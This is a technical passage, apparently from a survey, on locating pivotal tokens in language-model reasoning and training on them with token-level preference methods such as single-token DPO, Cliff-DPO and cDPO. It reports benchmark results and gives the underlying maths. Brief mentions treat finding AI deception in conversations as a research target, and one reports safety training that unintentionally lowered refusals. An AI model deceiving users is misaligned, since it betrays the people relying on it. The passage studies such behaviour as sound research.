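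Neighbouring segments also share their stored estimates, so one estimate that is wrong by chance can produce two false reports, as it can in the cliff test. The search narrows to the bad estimate from both sides and reports the two tokens next to it, one as harmful and the other as helpful. Running fresh rollouts around each reported token would catch most of these errors and take little extra compute, since the search reports only a few tokens per response.

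### Choosing which questions to search

Abdin and colleagues searched only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare when a question is very easy or very hard. The averaging relation from the first section explains why. The possible changes at each position average to zero, so changes at different positions are uncorrelated. Across many sampled responses to one question, their squares must therefore add up, on average, to the variance of the final outcome:

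$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \Delta_t^2\Bigr] = p_0(1-p_0),$$

where *p*₀ is the success probability from the prompt alone. A change of 0.2 uses up at least 0.04 of this total, so a response can contain at most 25*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) such tokens on average. The limit is 6.25 when *p*₀ is 0.5 and 4 when it is 0.2 or 0.8. It drops to about 1.2 at 0.95 and 0.25 at 0.99. Actual numbers are probably far lower, since Ko and colleagues found fewer than one cliff token for every two traces.

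The filter also keeps a search with a threshold of 0.2 from stopping at its first comparison. A finished response has a success probability of 0 or 1, so if *p*₀ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the total change is at least 0.2.

But the filter excludes problems that the model almost never solves, where it arguably has the most to learn, and rare failures on problems that it usually solves. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, its success probability must fall from 0.95 to 0 in each wrong solution, whether at one token or over many, but it takes about 20 samples to obtain one wrong solution. For mathematics, it makes sense to spend the budget on other problems. The same filter would be a poor choice for rare but serious behaviour, since a model that deceived users in 2% of conversations would fall well outside the range. It would be better to sample until deception occurs and then search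 those trajectories.

### Checking every few tokens

Measuring the success probability only at regular intervals also saves rollouts. Ko and colleagues tested this on the traces in which they had already located every cliff token. They divided each trace into chunks of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens and flagged a chunk if the success probability fell by more than the cliff threshold between its start and its end. Precision is the share of flagged chunks that contained a cliff token, and recall is the share of cliff tokens that were in flagged chunks.

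| Chunk size | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 60.2% | 40.7% |
| 8 tokens | 60.8% | 37.9% |
| 16 tokens | 62.1% | 35.9% |
| 32 tokens | 62.3% | 34.5% |

Even the smallest chunks missed most cliffs. Ko and colleagues explain that a sharp fall can go undetected when success recovers within the same chunk, while several small falls can add up and be mistaken for a cliff.

Chunk size matters surprisingly little. Shrinking the chunks from 32 tokens to 4 takes eight times as many estimates but raises recall by only six percentage points. Most of the missed falls must therefore shrink or reverse within a few tokens, which leaves the model little room to notice and correct an error. Sampling noise would produce this pattern. If about 40% of the reported cliffs are false, as the rough calculation in the previous section suggested, and the chunks skipped all of those, recall for real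 cliffs would be between 58% and 68%. That is considerably higher than the recall in the table, but the chunks would still miss about a third or more of the real cliffs.

Ko and colleagues did not run PTS, but the same masking affects it. PTS reaches a single token only if every larger segment containing it, including one of about 32 tokens, passes the threshold. It should therefore find no more than a check of those 32-token segments would with the same threshold. A sensible compromise would be to start from fixed chunks and use binary search only inside the ones that change. In a 512-token response, this adds about 15 estimates and prevents distant events from cancelling out. Searching by sentence, as Merrill and Srivastava do for deception, also reduces the number of positions to check.

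### Sharing rollouts between neighbouring tokens

Where the success probability barely changes from token to token, estimates at neighbouring positions mostly repeat the same measurement, so 20 rollouts from each of ten neighbouring positions provide nearly as much information as 200 rollouts from one of them. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues use this to improve rough estimates. Their method first looks for positions where the distribution of final answers changes abruptly and cuts the response there. Within each piece, it pools the answers from neighbouring positions, giving nearer ones more weight. It never pools across a cut, because that would blur the sharp changes the researchers want to find.

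On Llama-3-8B, with estimates at every token, smoothing made 5 rollouts per position about as accurate as 110 unsmoothed ones, a 22-fold gain. The gain fell to 7.3-fold at 30 rollouts and 1.6-fold at 100. With estimates at every fourth token, the gain was 5-fold at 5 rollouts and 3.3-fold at 30, and there was none at 100. Results for a reasoning model with estimates at every sentence were similar to those for every fourth token.

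These are averages over whole responses, which are mostly flat, and the method is less accurate near pivotal tokens. Smoothing improved the estimates around changes of at least 0.10 but gave no clear benefit at a cut-off of 0.15. At 0.20, the size that Abdin and colleagues used to mark pivotal tokens in the cubic example, it was slightly worse than using the raw data. Wide spacing also increases error most in these regions. With 30 rollouts per position, the average error near changes rose from 0.067 at a spacing of 4 tokens to 0.159 at 16. It hardly rose further at 32 or 64, because the method was already effectively missing the change at 16.

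Bigelow and colleagues estimate an overall saving of about 15-fold within flat stretches, and about 4-fold if the analysis must still locate the sharp changes accurately. The 4-fold figure is the relevant one for building training pairs, and it may be optimistic for the largest changes. The method's 90% intervals are also too narrow for researchers to judge whether a fall is real, since they contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions with fairly short rollouts. For now, smoothing seems most useful as a first pass that shows where to run a larger number of fresh rollouts.

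### Predicting how a rollout will end

Ko and colleagues suggest developing predictors to replace some rollouts. This is possible in principle because a prefix has a definite success probability for a given model and sampling settings, and a predictor could learn to estimate it from the text or the model's activations. Predicting where a future failure will occur is harder. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) proves that the prefix determines this position only if it is the same in every possible continuation. Otherwise, the position depends on tokens the model has not sampled yet.

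A more modest use is to stop a rollout once its result looks clear. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tests this on AI agents, whose rollouts can include many actions as well as text. A trained predictor estimates the chance of success from a partial rollout and stops the rollout if it is at least 90% confident of success or failure. On Tau2-Bench and BFCLv3, two tests of agents that use software tools, it stopped 45% and 37% of rollouts early and saved 20% and 16% of all generation steps. Its predictions for the stopped rollouts were right 84% and 90% of the time. On AgentClinic, a medical benchmark, it did little better than chance, though it stopped far fewer rollouts.

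This is probably a bad tradeoff for finding pivotal tokens. A 20% saving on Tau2-Bench would allow 80 rollouts instead of 64, which lowers the standard error at a success probability of 0.5 from 0.063 to 0.056. But the predictor would mislabel about 7% of all rollouts, and if most of those errors were in the same direction, they could shift the estimate by up to 0.07. The shift would cancel out when comparing the positions before and after a token only if the predictor made the same errors at both.

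## Preference training on one token at a time

Once a search has found a pivotal token, training can target that single choice. The text before the token becomes the query, and two alternative next tokens become the preferred and rejected continuations. Published results for this kind of training come mostly from mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code.

For each pair, Abdin and colleagues pick one token that raises the success probability and one that lowers it. Every pivotal position has both kinds, because the gains and losses there average to zero. The two tokens come from rollouts that PTS has already sampled from just before the pivotal token. In the cubic-equation example, about 349 of 529 such rollouts would begin with "product" and about 164 with "negative". The tokens are on-policy, meaning that the model would plausibly produce them itself from that prefix, so the pairs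 concern choices that come up when the model runs.

One such pair comes from a Python problem about reordering numbers so that each is either double or one third of the one before it. Partway through a condition, the preferred next token is the variable name "other" and the rejected one is "num". A correct condition could start with either name, but the model was more likely to finish it correctly after "other".

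### The loss and its gradient

Write *s* for the prefix, *a* for the preferred token and *r* for the rejected one. The DPO loss for one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(r \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid s)}\right].$$

Ko and colleagues use the same loss for cliff tokens. The preferred and rejected tokens follow the same prefix, which avoids Abdin and colleagues' objection that whole-response DPO compares words from two unrelated stretches of text.

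A model computes its probabilities by giving every token *v* a score *z*ᵥ and setting π(*v* | *s*) to exp(*z*ᵥ) divided by the sum of the same exponential over the whole vocabulary. In the ratio of two probabilities that sum cancels, so log π(*a* | *s*) − log π(*r* | *s*) is simply *z*ₐ − *z*ᵣ. The gradient at the scores is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_a} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(u)), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_r} = +\beta\,(1-\sigma(u)), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = 0 \ \text{ for every other token } v.$$

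A descent step on the scores raises the preferred token's score, lowers the rejected token's score by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred token would lower every other token's score in proportion to its probability. The size of the gradient on the two scores also doesn't depend on how likely either token is, so the imbalance that favoured "(a" over "negative" in whole-response training disappears. When training starts, the model equals the reference, *u* is 0, and the gradient on each of the two scores has size β/2.

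In practice, training changes the network's weights, which produce the scores in every context, so it cannot adjust two scores at one prefix and nothing else. The effects on other contexts make the method useful, since the exact prefix will hardly ever occur again. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an example with whole responses. One gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. It also raised the probability of reworded versions of the preferred response, while unrelated responses hardly changed.

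### What a fixed change in scores achieves

Suppose the preferred token has a probability of 0.31 and the rejected one 0.66, as "negative" and "product" did for GPT-4o. In this invented case, the model succeeds 80% of the time after the preferred token, 10% after the rejected one and 20% after any other. Training then raises the preferred token's score by 0.5 and lowers the rejected token's by 0.5, without changing the success rates after each token. The table compares this with a case in which the rejected token starts with a probability of 0.995.

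| | Open choice, before | Open choice, after | Near-certain choice, before | Near-certain choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred token | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Rejected token | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| All other tokens | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Success probability | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.103 | 0.108 |

In both cases, the odds of the preferred token against the rejected one grow by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. This makes the preferred token the more likely one in the open choice and raises the success probability by half, but it changes almost nothing in the near-certain choice. To make the two tokens equally likely, each score would have to move by about 0.38 in the open choice and 2.8 in the near-certain one. With the top-*p* sampling that Ko and colleagues used, the change from 0.995 to 0.988 would have no effect, because the sampler would still discard every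 token except the rejected one.

### Phi-4's pivotal-token stage

Abdin and colleagues used pivotal pairs to train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran two rounds of DPO. The first round, on the pivotal pairs, used 250,297 pairs. The second used about 850,000 pairs of whole responses, which GPT-4o had ranked for accuracy, style and detail.

| Type of data | Pairs | Share |
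|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 132,859 | 53% |
| Mathematics | 76,552 | 31% |
| C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Rust | 21,806 | 9% |
| Python | 16,080 | 6% |
| Safety, and questions the model cannot answer | 3,000 | 1% |

More than half of the pairs came from multiple-choice questions, where a correct answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning than it is in mathematics. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so a question it does not understand can pass the filter for success rates between 20% and 80%. Rollouts that reach the right letter through bad reasoning also count as successes.

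Abdin and colleagues evaluated the model after each round and trained a version that skipped the pivotal round, to see what each round contributed. The benchmarks included GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro, which has hard multiple-choice questions across many subjects, and HumanEval, which has programming problems. They also included DROP, which tests reading comprehension, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows strict formatting instructions, and ArenaHard, which uses a GPT-4 model to judge open-ended answers.

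| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | + pivotal pairs | + whole-response pairs | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Adding the pivotal round to ordinary DPO raised GPQA from 52.4 to 56.1 and MATH from 77.6 to 80.4. On MATH, the pivotal round alone did as well as both together. It also raised ArenaHard by almost ten points over fine-tuning, although its pairs contain no judgments about style. The results have no error bars, and some of the gaps are small. The GPQA version in the table has 198 questions, so the 3.7-point gain is about seven questions.

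The pivotal round helped, but these results do not show how much of the improvement came from targeting single tokens. The two rounds used different questions, and the pivotal round judged answers mostly with answer keys and test suites, while the other round relied on GPT-4o's opinion. Abdin and colleagues did not train a version on whole-response pairs from the pivotal round's questions, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Such a version would also have learned from a quarter of a million extra pairs with reliable labels, and it might have gained just as much.

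### Training on cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison, because their whole-response baseline uses the same problems as their method, Cliff-DPO. They located cliff tokens in solutions to the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, took the ten most likely next tokens at each cliff, and ran 64 rollouts from each candidate. They then paired the original cliff token with every candidate that was not itself a cliff, treating the candidate as the preferred token, so one cliff could supply several pairs.

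This rule is looser than Abdin and colleagues' requirement that one token raise the success probability and the other lower it. Suppose the estimated success probability is 0.60 before a cliff token and 0.35 after it. An alternative with an estimate of 0.40 does not count as a cliff, so it qualifies as the preferred token, even though its 0.05 advantage over the cliff token could easily be noise when each estimate comes from 64 rollouts.

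They trained separate versions of three models on deterministic cliffs (where the model was almost certain to write the token), uncertain cliffs (where the token was the most likely of several options) and sampled-off cliffs (where the token was a less likely one drawn by chance). The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500, in that order, averaged over three training runs. It also includes cDPO, Lin and colleagues' method of weighting tokens within whole responses, for comparison.

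| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 / 78.2 / 48.1 | 39.3 / 36.0 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 57.0 / 51.6 |
| Whole-response DPO | 83.2 / 78.4 / 47.6 | 40.8 / 35.7 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 56.6 / 52.6 |
| cDPO | 84.7 / 81.7 / 49.1 | 45.1 / 41.4 / 26.3 | 66.4 / 61.4 / 54.0 |
| Deterministic cliffs | 82.1 / 78.1 / 48.5 | 41.5 / 36.2 / 26.6 | 63.7 / 57.3 / 51.9 |
| Uncertain cliffs | 84.6 / 79.6 / 50.8 | 44.5 / 37.4 / 27.9 | 66.8 / 62.0 / 53.7 |
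| Sampled-off cliffs | 83.1 / 78.3 / 49.1 | 45.6 / 40.4 / 29.6 | 66.8 / 62.9 / 54.9 |

Cliff-DPO with the best single type of cliff for each model beat whole-response DPO by two to four points on average over the three benchmarks. It nearly tied with cDPO, scoring about one point higher for the two small models and 0.2 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM1K, cDPO scored highest for both Llama models. On the 2025 AIME, every version scored below 5%, too low for a useful ranking.

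This is the best available evidence that single-token pairs can outperform whole responses, but Cliff-DPO used far more generation than the DPO baseline. The baseline used 64 complete solutions to each problem and made one pair from them, whereas finding cliffs requires 64 rollouts from every token. The token counts for Llama-3.1-8B imply responses of roughly 240 tokens, so labelling its cliffs took on the order of 120 times as much generation, ignoring any savings from early stopping and the extra rollouts from alternative tokens. Cliff-DPO used training tokens efficiently, applying its loss to only 20,848 positions for the uncertain cliffs, compared with almost two million for DPO. Nobody has shown what DPO would achieve if it used the same amount of generation on more problems and more pairs.

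The differences between cliff types are also less clear than they appear in the table, because much of the advantage of uncertain and sampled-off cliffs over deterministic ones came from having many more pairs. When Ko and colleagues cut all three sets to the same size, that advantage shrank to about half a point for Llama-3.1-8B and one point for Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over the benchmarks. For Llama-3.2-1B, the deterministic set did slightly better.

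Ko and colleagues attribute the weak results for deterministic cliffs to near-certain tokens being hard to shift. On held-out cliffs from the three evaluation sets, training on deterministic pairs lowered the average probability of deterministic cliff tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points. Training on uncertain pairs lowered the probability of uncertain cliff tokens by 1.56 to 4.99 points, and training on sampled-off pairs lowered that of sampled-off cliff tokens by 0.09 to 2.72 points.

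For Qwen3-0.6B, the small drop seems to come from the arithmetic in the near-certain example above, not from a failure to move the scores. A fall of 0.06 points from about 99.9% multiplies the odds of writing some other token by roughly 1.5, while the fall of 4.99 points, from 63.0% to 58.0%, multiplies them by only about 1.2. These rough figures, based on averages, suggest that training shifted the deterministic tokens' scores at least as much as those of the less certain tokens. Another explanation for the poor results is that deterministic cliffs are false alarms, so many of these pairs may train the model to avoid a good token.

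The probability changes don't fully explain the gains from the other two types either. Ko and colleagues measured accuracy on these benchmarks with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. A sampled-off cliff token is by definition not the most likely, so greedy decoding would never have picked it at that position, and lowering its probability there cannot improve the score. Training on sampled-off cliffs must have helped by changing which token was most likely at other positions. There is some sign of this in Llama-3.2-1B, where it lowered the probability of uncertain cliff tokens by 6.61 points, more than training on uncertain cliffs did.

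### Likelihood displacement

DPO rewards a wider gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, and this gap can widen even if both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. The lost probability moves to other responses, which may be worse than either of the original two.

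In a safety training experiment, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals over compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a second model chose the better one. Training lowered the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, apparently because making one refusal less likely also made refusals in general less likely.

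If training on a single-token pair could move the scores directly, it would raise the preferred token's score, lower the rejected token's and leave the rest unchanged, so the preferred token's probability could only increase. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for training that leaves the hidden state fixed. The hidden state is the vector of numbers that the network computes from the prefix. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state.

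Real training changes the hidden state too, which moves every token's score at once. The hidden state moves in the direction **w**ₐ − **w**ᵣ, the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Considering only this movement, Razin and colleagues' result for a single pair reduces to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; (\mathbf{w}_a - \bar{\mathbf{w}})\cdot(\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_r), \qquad \bar{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\,\mathbf{w}_v.$$

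The preferred token loses probability if its vector lies less far in that direction than the average token's, weighted by probability.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Let the vectors be (1, 1) for "No", (1.5, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents negation. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" gives (−0.5, 1), which points away from negation because "Never" has more of it. One full step in this direction changes the score of "No" by +0.5, "Never" by −0.75 and "Yes" by +1.5. If their probabilities start at 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, they end at about 0.38, 0.01 and 0.61. The loss has fallen because "No" is now about 42 times as likely as "Never", up from 12 times, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

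Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and trained on one prompt and one pair of single-token answers at a time. The preferred token's probability fell at some point in every run, with average falls of 0.21 to 0.96 for the pairs they report. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. Some falls were harmless. For example, when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space.

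Single-token pairs therefore remove one cause of displacement but do not rule it out. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues trace much of the effect to similarity between the hidden states of the two responses. Their CHES score adds up the hidden states along each response, takes the dot product of the two sums and subtracts the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. Higher scores predicted larger falls in the preferred response's probability, and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for response length, prevented the loss of refusals. In a single-token pair, both sums consist of the same hidden state, so the score is zero and only the tokens' own vectors matter.

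*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) describes displacement as most likely when two responses differ in only a few tokens, which would make pairs that differ in one token especially prone to it. But Razin and colleagues tested this on a general preference dataset and found that the number of differing tokens predicted displacement poorly. The formula above gives a more specific warning sign, since it implies that displacement requires a third token that has a substantial share of the probability or rises far enough to get one. If the preferred and rejected tokens share all of the probability, the formula simplifies to π(*r* | *s*) times the squared length of **w**ₐ − **w**ᵣ, which is always positive. At a position like "negative" against "product", where the two tokens have 97% of the probability, training very likely raises the preferred token's probability at first. The risk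 of displacement is greater when the rejected token is rare and several other continuations are plausible, as at some sampled-off cliffs.

Razin and colleagues show that training on many pairs can also lower a preferred token's probability when another pair rejects the same token, and that the effect is larger when the two contexts have similar hidden states. Pivotal pairs are likely to include such conflicts, because the same operator or function word can help in one solution and hurt in another. Ko and colleagues report probabilities only for rejected tokens, and Abdin and colleagues report none after training, so neither study shows how often preferred tokens became less likely. The gains in accuracy suggest that any such decreases did little harm overall.

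### Side effects of pushing too far

A different risk is that the DPO loss's push on the scores weakens slowly. The push on each score is β(1 − σ(*u*)), which starts at β/2 and never reaches zero. With β at 0.1, the value Ko and colleagues used, the gap between the two scores must widen by about 29 before the push falls to a tenth of its starting size, although a widening of 1 was enough to reverse the open choice in the example above.

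Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, ran into this problem when they trained models to avoid overused phrases in fiction. Their pairs have the same form as pivotal pairs, except that the rejected token is the first token of a banned phrase and they use no rollouts. They trained Gemma-3-12B on lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. DPO removed 81% to 82% of the patterns, but it lowered a writing-quality score from 67.8 to between 54.6 and 63.0, and the longest list gave the lowest score. Vocabulary became less varied, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.8% to between 84.7% and 86.4%.

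Paech and colleagues then trained on the same pairs with their own loss. It stops increasing a preferred token's lead in score once that lead reaches a set margin, and it penalises changes to the scores of all the other tokens. It also raises the scores of several acceptable alternatives at once instead of one. Training with this loss removed 83% to 92% of the patterns and kept writing quality within about one point of the original. When they effectively disabled the margin, quality collapsed to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, raising DPO's β to 1.0 also protected quality, but it removed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for the new loss.

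Removing a model's favourite phrases takes larger changes than Cliff-DPO made. Ko and colleagues trained for a single pass and moved most cliff tokens by only a few percentage points. In a further test, Paech and colleagues found that DPO did little damage until the model ranked about 40% of the pairs correctly, after which quality fell sharply. Training on pivotal pairs until the model reliably avoids the rejected token would probably require similar safeguards and tests of abilities that the pairs do not cover.

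## Weighting tokens within whole responses

Training on single-token pairs requires a search for the token and discards the rest of both solutions. The alternative is to keep ordinary pairs of complete responses but give some tokens more weight in the loss. cDPO, which Lin and colleagues tested on mathematics, sets these weights by contrastive estimation instead of rollouts.

### Contrastive estimation

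cDPO has five steps.

1. Sample 64 solutions to each training problem and sort them by whether the final answer is right.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model, the positive model, on one randomly chosen correct solution to each problem.
3. Fine-tune another copy, the negative model, on solutions that reach the most common wrong answers, enough to cover half of the wrong solutions. If three of ten wrong solutions give the answer *a*, two give *b* and the other five all differ, the negative model trains on one solution ending in *a* and one ending in *b*.
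4. Run both models over each wrong solution and compare the probabilities they give each token.
5. Train the original model on pairs of correct and wrong solutions, using the comparison to weight the tokens of the wrong one.

Write *P*₊ and *P*₋ for the probabilities from the positive and negative models. The score of token *t* in a wrong solution is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{Z_t}\cdot\frac{P_+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1+\alpha}}{P_-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha}},$$

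where *Z*ₜ makes the scores of all possible tokens at that position add up to 1. Lin and colleagues set α, the strength of the contrast, to 1. A low score means that the token is unlikely in correct solutions, likely in wrong ones, or both. The loss is the DPO loss with a new term for the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(m(y_w) - m_s(y_l)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad m_s(y_l) = \beta \sum_t (1 - s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}.$$

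The loss therefore penalises each token in the wrong solution in proportion to one minus its score, while the correct solution keeps its ordinary term *m*(*y*_w).

There is a good reason to expect the contrast to carry information about success. Suppose the positive model had learned exactly how the original model writes when it ends up right, and the negative model how it writes when it ends up wrong. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of their probabilities would then be

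$$\frac{P_+(y_t)}{P_-(y_t)} = \frac{p_t/(1-p_t)}{p_{t-1}/(1-p_{t-1})},$$

which is the factor by which the token changes the odds of success. Two perfect models would reveal the effect of every token without a single rollout.

The table applies this ideal case to four tokens. Two are the pivotal tokens from the cubic-equation example, treated as if they had appeared in a wrong solution, and two are invented tokens that have no effect on success. The table treats all the alternatives at a position as one token. The last two rows give the size of the push on the token's own score, without the factor that DPO applies to the whole pair.

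| | "negative" | "(a" | Improbable, no effect | Probable, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's probability | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Success probability, before and after | 0.42, 0.93 | 0.95, 0.71 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Positive model's probability | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Negative model's probability | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Score *s* | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
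| Penalty weight 1 − *s* | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Downward push in DPO | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Downward push in cDPO | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.81 | below 0.001 |

cDPO keeps the full penalty on the harmful "(a" and almost removes the penalty on the helpful "negative". But the improbable token with no effect still gets nearly as strong a push as "(a". When the two models agree, the score is simply the token's probability, so any unusual choice of word gets a high penalty weight. Even with perfect models, then, cDPO mainly protects helpful tokens in wrong solutions and does little to separate harmful tokens from merely improbable ones.

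### Why only the rejected response has weights

Lin and colleagues don't weight tokens in correct solutions because encouraging particular tokens can inadvertently penalise other valid ones. A position in a correct solution often has several good continuations, and raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the others. Ordinary DPO already has this drawback at every token of a preferred response, so it isn't a strong argument against weighting.

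The choice also leaves half of the credit assignment problem unsolved. If "(a" appears in a correct solution, as it did for GPT-4o, cDPO raises its probability just as DPO does. Abdin and colleagues criticize the method for this and note that their own search produces both preferred and rejected tokens.

### Results in mathematics

Lin and colleagues trained three base models on GSM8K and MATH. The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions, TokenDPO, and RPO. TokenDPO controls drift from the reference model token by token, and RPO adds a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH500.

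| Training | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 / 16.8 | 80.4 / 42.2 | 64.1 / 31.4 | 67.0 / 30.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 61.2 / 17.2 | 82.1 / 43.0 | 67.1 / 32.6 | 70.1 / 30.9 |
| DPO, better of two versions | 59.7 / 17.0 | 87.8 / 41.2 | 66.5 / 33.4 | 71.3 / 30.5 |
| TokenDPO | 62.3 / 17.8 | 83.3 / 42.2 | 69.6 / 32.4 | 71.7 / 30.8 |
| RPO | 67.5 / 18.4 | 89.7 / 43.8 | 68.9 / 34.8 | 75.4 / 32.3 |
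| cDPO | 67.9 / 19.6 | 90.8 / 45.6 | 72.9 / 35.0 | 77.2 / 33.4 |

cDPO has the highest score in every column. Its average lead over RPO is 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH500, and most of the GSM8K lead comes from DeepSeek-Math-7B. Lin and colleagues mark all of cDPO's results as significant at *p* < 0.005, but this can hardly refer to RPO throughout, since 35.0 against 34.8 on 500 problems is a difference of one problem.

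RPO has no token weights, yet it achieves about 4 of the 6 points that cDPO gains over DPO on GSM8K. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping correct solutions likely. In training curves for Llama-3-8B, DPO lowered the probability of both correct and wrong solutions, the likelihood displacement described in the previous section. cDPO raised the probability of correct solutions and sharply lowered that of wrong ones. Part of this difference could arise because the weights shrink only the rejected side of the loss. A version that gave every rejected token the average weight would test this, but the comparison does not include one. Lin and colleagues also gave cDPO twice the learning rate of the baselines to make up for the smaller weights, which also doubles the effect of the correct solutions on training updates.

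Later tests by other groups found smaller gains. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, cDPO beat whole-response DPO on GSM8K by 1.5 to 4.3 points. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported an average advantage of 0.8 points across three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### How much cheaper it is than rollouts

Lin and colleagues estimate that contrastive estimation needs as little as 0.002% of the computation of rollouts on GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems. They count 78,393 forward passes for training the two models and two more per problem for scoring one wrong solution:

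$$\frac{78{,}393 + 2 \times 7{,}500}{581{,}425 \times 7{,}500} \approx 0.002\%.$$

This fraction mixes two units, because each pass in the numerator covers a whole solution while each pass in the denominator generates one token. At about 135 tokens per solution, the passes in the numerator process about 12.6 million tokens, or 0.3% of the 4.4 billion that rollouts would generate.

The estimate also omits the compute used to sample the training data. Drawing 64 solutions of 135 tokens for each of 7,500 problems takes another 65 million tokens, which brings the total to about 1.8%, or roughly 800 times the published figure. Some of that sampling would be needed anyway to build preference pairs, and a GPU reads existing text faster than it generates new text, so 1.8% is on the high side.

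Even so, contrastive estimation takes less than a fiftieth of the compute needed for rollouts from every token. The advantage grows with solution length, because the compute for sampling solutions rises only in proportion to length. But a binary search would also take much less compute than exhaustive rollouts. If each solution had one pivotal token, a search with 64 rollouts per estimate would need about nine estimates, or very roughly 7% of the exhaustive compute. Contrastive estimation takes about a quarter of the compute of such a search on GSM8K.

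### Learned scores and measured probabilities

Abdin and colleagues object mainly that cDPO relies on learned proxies, while their search estimates the success probability directly. The proxy can fail because neither model learns the full distribution that the ideal relation above requires. The positive model is trained on only one correct solution to each problem, and the negative model is trained on only the common wrong answers. If correct solutions tend to be shorter, for instance, the contrast may penalise phrases typical of long solutions even where they do no harm. A contrastive score also lacks the error bar that a rollout estimate has, and scoring more wrong solutions would not remove its biases.

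In return, cDPO gives a graded weight to every token in every wrong solution, including tokens whose effects are too small to pass a threshold. Its two models also pool evidence across problems, whereas rollouts measure each prefix from scratch. This approach seems good enough in practice, since cDPO nearly tied with Cliff-DPO in Ko and colleagues' tests.

### Weighting both responses

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, also contrast two models, but they weight preferred and rejected responses alike. They use only the ratio of the two probabilities:

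$$w_t = \exp\!\left(\pm\,\text{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{P_+(y_t)}{P_-(y_t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right),$$

with a plus sign for preferred responses and a minus sign for rejected ones. Clipping limits the log-ratio to the range from −0.5 to 1.5, so that a few extreme estimates cannot dominate.

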